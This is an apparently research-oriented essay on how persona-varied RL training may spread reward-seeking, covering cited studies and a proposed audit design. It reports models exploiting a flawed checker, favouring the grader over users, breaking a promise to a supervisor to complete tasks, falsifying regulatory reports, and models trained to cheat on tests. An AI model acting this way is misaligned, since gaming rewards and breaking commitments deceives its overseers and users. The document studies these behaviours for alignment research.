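Training with personas can also reinforce a habit that isn't part of any persona. The prompt changes from rollout to rollout, but the same program scores every answer, so training favors whatever earns reward under all the personas. That could be sound reasoning, such as trying a formula on a smaller case, or a habit of guessing what the checker rewards and supplying it. Both lead to the same answer on most tasks, so accuracy alone isn't enough to distinguish them.

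### Why general habits spread

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., 2026) introduces a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common. The paper predicts that, at fixed compute, more varied training favors strategies that work across environments, such as seeking reward.

A formula in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) helps explain why this might happen. If a behavior appears in a fraction π of rollouts, and those rollouts have a mean advantage of Ā, each batch under GRPO raises the logarithm of the behavior's weight by

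Δθ = κη · π · Ā

where κη is a constant for the training recipe. The Beam team compared predictions made before reinforcement learning with the results of 318 post-training runs. Prevalence and advantage together predicted the changes better than prevalence alone.

Suppose five personas get equal shares of the rollouts. The model tries a smaller case in 40% of rollouts under every persona, with a mean advantage of +0.3. It recalculates every line only under the auditor persona, in 60% of that persona's rollouts, with a mean advantage of +0.5. Over the whole batch, the first habit gains 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.12 (in units of κη) and the second gains 0.2 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.06. The habit shared by all personas spreads twice as fast, although it helps less when the model uses it.

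This calculation assumes that whatever the model learns under one persona applies fully under the others. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) analyzes a simplified model in which a strategy's gain on one prompt carries over to another in proportion to a coefficient c. If persona prompts behave the same way, the habit of trying a smaller case gains 0.024 under the auditor prompt from the auditor's own rollouts, plus 0.024c from each of the other four personas. This total exceeds the 0.06 gained by the auditor's own habit only if c is above 0.375. Under the plain prompt, which has no rollouts in this example, trying a smaller case gains 0.12c and the auditor's habit gains 0.06c, so trying a smaller case gains more at any positive c.

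A trait doesn't have to cause the reward to spread. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies the Price equation from evolutionary biology, which for a trained model can take the form

Δ(mean of z) = Cov(w, z) + E[w Δz]

Here z is how strongly a response shows the trait, w is the factor by which training multiplies the response's probability, and Δz is any change in z for the same response. The first term is positive for any trait that tends to accompany reward. In an experiment with GRPO on grade-school mathematics, the researchers tracked three of a model's internal features. A feature's initial correlation with reward was associated with the direction training moved it, but the size and course of the change varied.

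A trait that is rare at the start of training can still dominate by the end. In *Physics of RL*, a blog post with a mathematical toy model, reward-seeking starts as an unlikely way of reasoning but comes to dominate if training is diverse enough. Each tenfold drop in its starting probability multiplies the diversity required by a roughly constant factor. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* gives a similar explanation in words, arguing that a goal that applies in every context gets reinforced in more contexts than a narrower one.

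The same pressure may reduce coverage. According to *All Work And No Play Makes Jack a Dull Boy* (2026), training can discourage a correct strategy if it is less general than the alternatives. Training could therefore discourage an approach that only one persona uses, even if it solves problems that no other approach solves.

### Are different personas different environments?

In reinforcement learning, an environment includes the tasks, the available actions and the rule that assigns rewards. A persona changes only the model's input text. The prediction about varied training depends on which habits stop earning reward when conditions change, even if a different input could be called a new environment.

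Suppose a model learns to exploit a checker that reads only the first line of a program's output. If training uses 20 equally common checkers and only one has this flaw, the exploit works on 5% of tasks, while guessing what each checker looks for may work on all of them. Varying the checkers therefore favors general reward-seeking over the exploit. If training instead uses 20 personas and only the flawed checker, the exploit works in every rollout. This favors both the exploit and general reward-seeking over habits that suit a single persona, but it doesn't favor either of the two over the other.

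A habit that appears under every persona may still be specific to one checker, so persona variety is at most a partial substitute for environment variety. Accuracy is steadier across personas after PerMix-RLVR training, but sound reasoning, general reward-seeking or a narrow trick could each explain this. Researchers could test the prediction directly by varying the personas, the checkers, both or neither, at equal compute, and measuring reward-seeking in each case.

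### Measuring reward-seeking with instilled beliefs

Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behavior depends on its beliefs about what the grader rewards. To measure it, they changed those beliefs and observed how the model's behavior changed. They instilled the beliefs after the training they were studying and did not use them to vary rollouts, so their results are not evidence that belief personas help exploration.

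Højmark and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of a model on synthetic memos, articles and papers. In one copy's documents, the grader rewards list comprehensions (a compact way to build a list in Python) and users prefer explicit loops. In the other copy's documents, the preferences are swapped. The documents describe only the preferences, because examples of AI models complying with them would encourage imitation. The researchers did not state the preferences in the prompt because the model might disbelieve them or recognize a test.

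Both preferences are necessary. When the documents covered only one authority, models inferred that the others wanted the same thing. With two in conflict, the measure is the gap

Δ = logit R(grader prefers f, user prefers the opposite) − logit R(grader prefers the opposite, user prefers f)

where R is the rate at which the model uses feature f, and logit R = log [R / (1 − R)]. A positive gap means the model sides with the grader. The other features were quotation marks and error handling, and the other authorities were OpenAI's leadership and a fictional EU law, which served as a control.

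To validate the method, the team trained models to please a known authority. They told gpt-oss-120b to act for that authority, kept the rollouts whose final action served it, and removed the instruction. They then had the model rewrite its reasoning as if pleasing the authority were its own goal, and fine-tuned it on the result. On short Python tasks, the model trained to please the grader used comprehensions 81 percentage points more often when the grader preferred them and users preferred loops than when those preferences were reversed. The model trained to please users was an exception and sided slightly with the grader on three of four evaluations.

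This recipe closely resembles filtering persona rollouts and then removing the persona. The resulting disposition affected even trivial choices of coding style. Rewriting the reasoning probably strengthened the disposition, so ordinary persona removal may have a smaller effect.

The main experiment compared four checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 for capabilities, without safety training. Averaged over 14 coding evaluations, the gap between the grader and each of the three other authorities grew in the grader's favor from the early to the late checkpoint. Gaps among the other three changed comparatively little. Of the four evaluations also used for validation, two showed a clear rise and two gave mixed results.

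The team also tested honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a file-editing tool, then choose between keeping the promise and completing the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards completion, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants completion | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
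| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The difference grew from about 0.75 to 4.2 in log-odds. Before the belief training, the late checkpoint already broke its promise at close to the 87% rate, so most of its change came from learning that the grader rewards honesty. Results were similar in a second task, where the model could falsify regulatory reports.

Training models to cheat on tests also made them more sensitive to the grader. When choosing between comprehensions and loops, ordinary gpt-oss-120b shifted toward the grader's preference by an average of 33 points, while a version trained to cheat shifted by 86. For Kimi K2.5, training to cheat raised the average shift from 2 points to 15.

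Højmark and colleagues checked whether later checkpoints simply absorb the documents better or reason for longer, along with other explanations, and found none adequate. They limit their claims to the kinds of tasks they tested. The effect may also depend on the training run, since the blogger vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, did not reproduce it with the same method on the open model Olmo 3 before and after RLVR. None of these experiments varied personas during reinforcement learning, so they show how to measure a shared disposition but not whether personas create one.

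### A proposed audit

The following audit is a proposal. It compares four ways of training the same model:

| Arm | Prompt during rollouts | Prompt during the update |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | Task alone | Task alone |
| Strategy instructions | Task and strategy | Task and strategy |
| Personas kept | Task and persona | Task and persona |
| Personas removed | Task and persona | Task alone |

All four arms should use the same starting checkpoint, tasks, checker and total compute, with at least three runs each. The two persona arms should use the same personas and assign them in the same way, for example two personas per group with four rollouts each. Both should use separate baselines, which matter most when the persona is removed. The researchers should decide in advance how to correct for the change of prompt.

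Researchers could test every trained model with no persona, with the training personas, and with unseen ones. Some of the unseen personas should be unlike any in training, and one should be an assistant that serves the user regardless of how it is scored. The starting checkpoint needs the same tests, because a disposition that is already common can grow during training even without the personas. Geodesic's *Toy models of initialisation effects on RL dynamics* describes these "rich-get-richer" dynamics.

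Under each kind of prompt, the researchers would measure:

- Accuracy, with both the training checker and a stricter one. A gain that disappears under the stricter checker probably comes from exploiting the first.
- Coverage, at the size of a training group and at a large number of attempts.
- Style, by asking a judge who can't see the prompt to match each response to a persona. With ten equally common personas, guessing would be right 10% of the time.
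- Stated beliefs, by asking the model what it aims for and whether it accepts claims that the training personas made.
- Behavior when the grader and the user want different things, using Højmark and colleagues' method on copies of each model.

The last measurement takes the most work because each model needs six fine-tuned copies, one for each combination of three coding features and two opposite sets of documents. Twelve trained models and the starting checkpoint would need 78 copies in total. Adding a control pair, such as one contrasting users with EU law, would double this to 156, but it would show whether a model has become more sensitive to the grader specifically or to instilled beliefs in general. A pilot with one feature and no control pair would need 26.

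The researchers should also check that the model can recall the instilled preferences under every persona, since a persona that interferes with recall would make the disposition look weaker than it is. With 300 rollouts for each rate and rates near 50%, a difference of less than about 11 points between two arms' gaps could be due to chance, even before accounting for variation between training runs.

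The next table shows what different outcomes would look like. "Higher" means higher than in the plain arm under the same prompt, and "grader gap" means how much the model's responses favor the grader over the user.

| Outcome | No persona | Training personas | Unseen personas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Useful transfer | Higher accuracy or coverage under both checkers, with no rise in the grader gap | Usually the same gain | The same gain, if the skill is general |
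| Trait leakage | A training persona's style or beliefs appear | Traits of one persona appear under another | Old traits appear even when they conflict with the new role |
| Shared disposition | Higher grader gap | Higher grader gap | Higher grader gap, even when the role is to serve the user |
| Disposition tied to the training personas | Little change in the grader gap | Higher grader gap | Higher only for similar personas |

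Suppose the grader gap in the plain arm is 10 points under every prompt. If keeping the personas produced a gap of 12 points with no persona, 40 with the training personas and 15 with unseen ones, the disposition would be tied to the training prompts. If removing them produced a gap of about 40 points under every prompt, the disposition would be shared across personas. But if the plain arm's gap were also 40 instead of 10, ordinary reinforcement learning would be enough to explain the result.

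A test with no persona could miss a disposition that is tied to the prompt. Puria (2026), in *Puria's Shortform*, raises this concern about inoculation prompting, which might reinforce reward-seeking and only tie it to features of the training environment. Keeping the personas could do the same. If the grader gap rises as much in the strategy arm as in the arm that keeps the personas, giving the model an identity is probably not the cause.

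If one of the training personas were eager to please the grader, trait leakage and a shared disposition would be hard to tell apart. The main audit should therefore leave out personas defined by winning or impressing an examiner, such as the ruthless competitor. Researchers could add one in a later run to measure how much it widens the gap.
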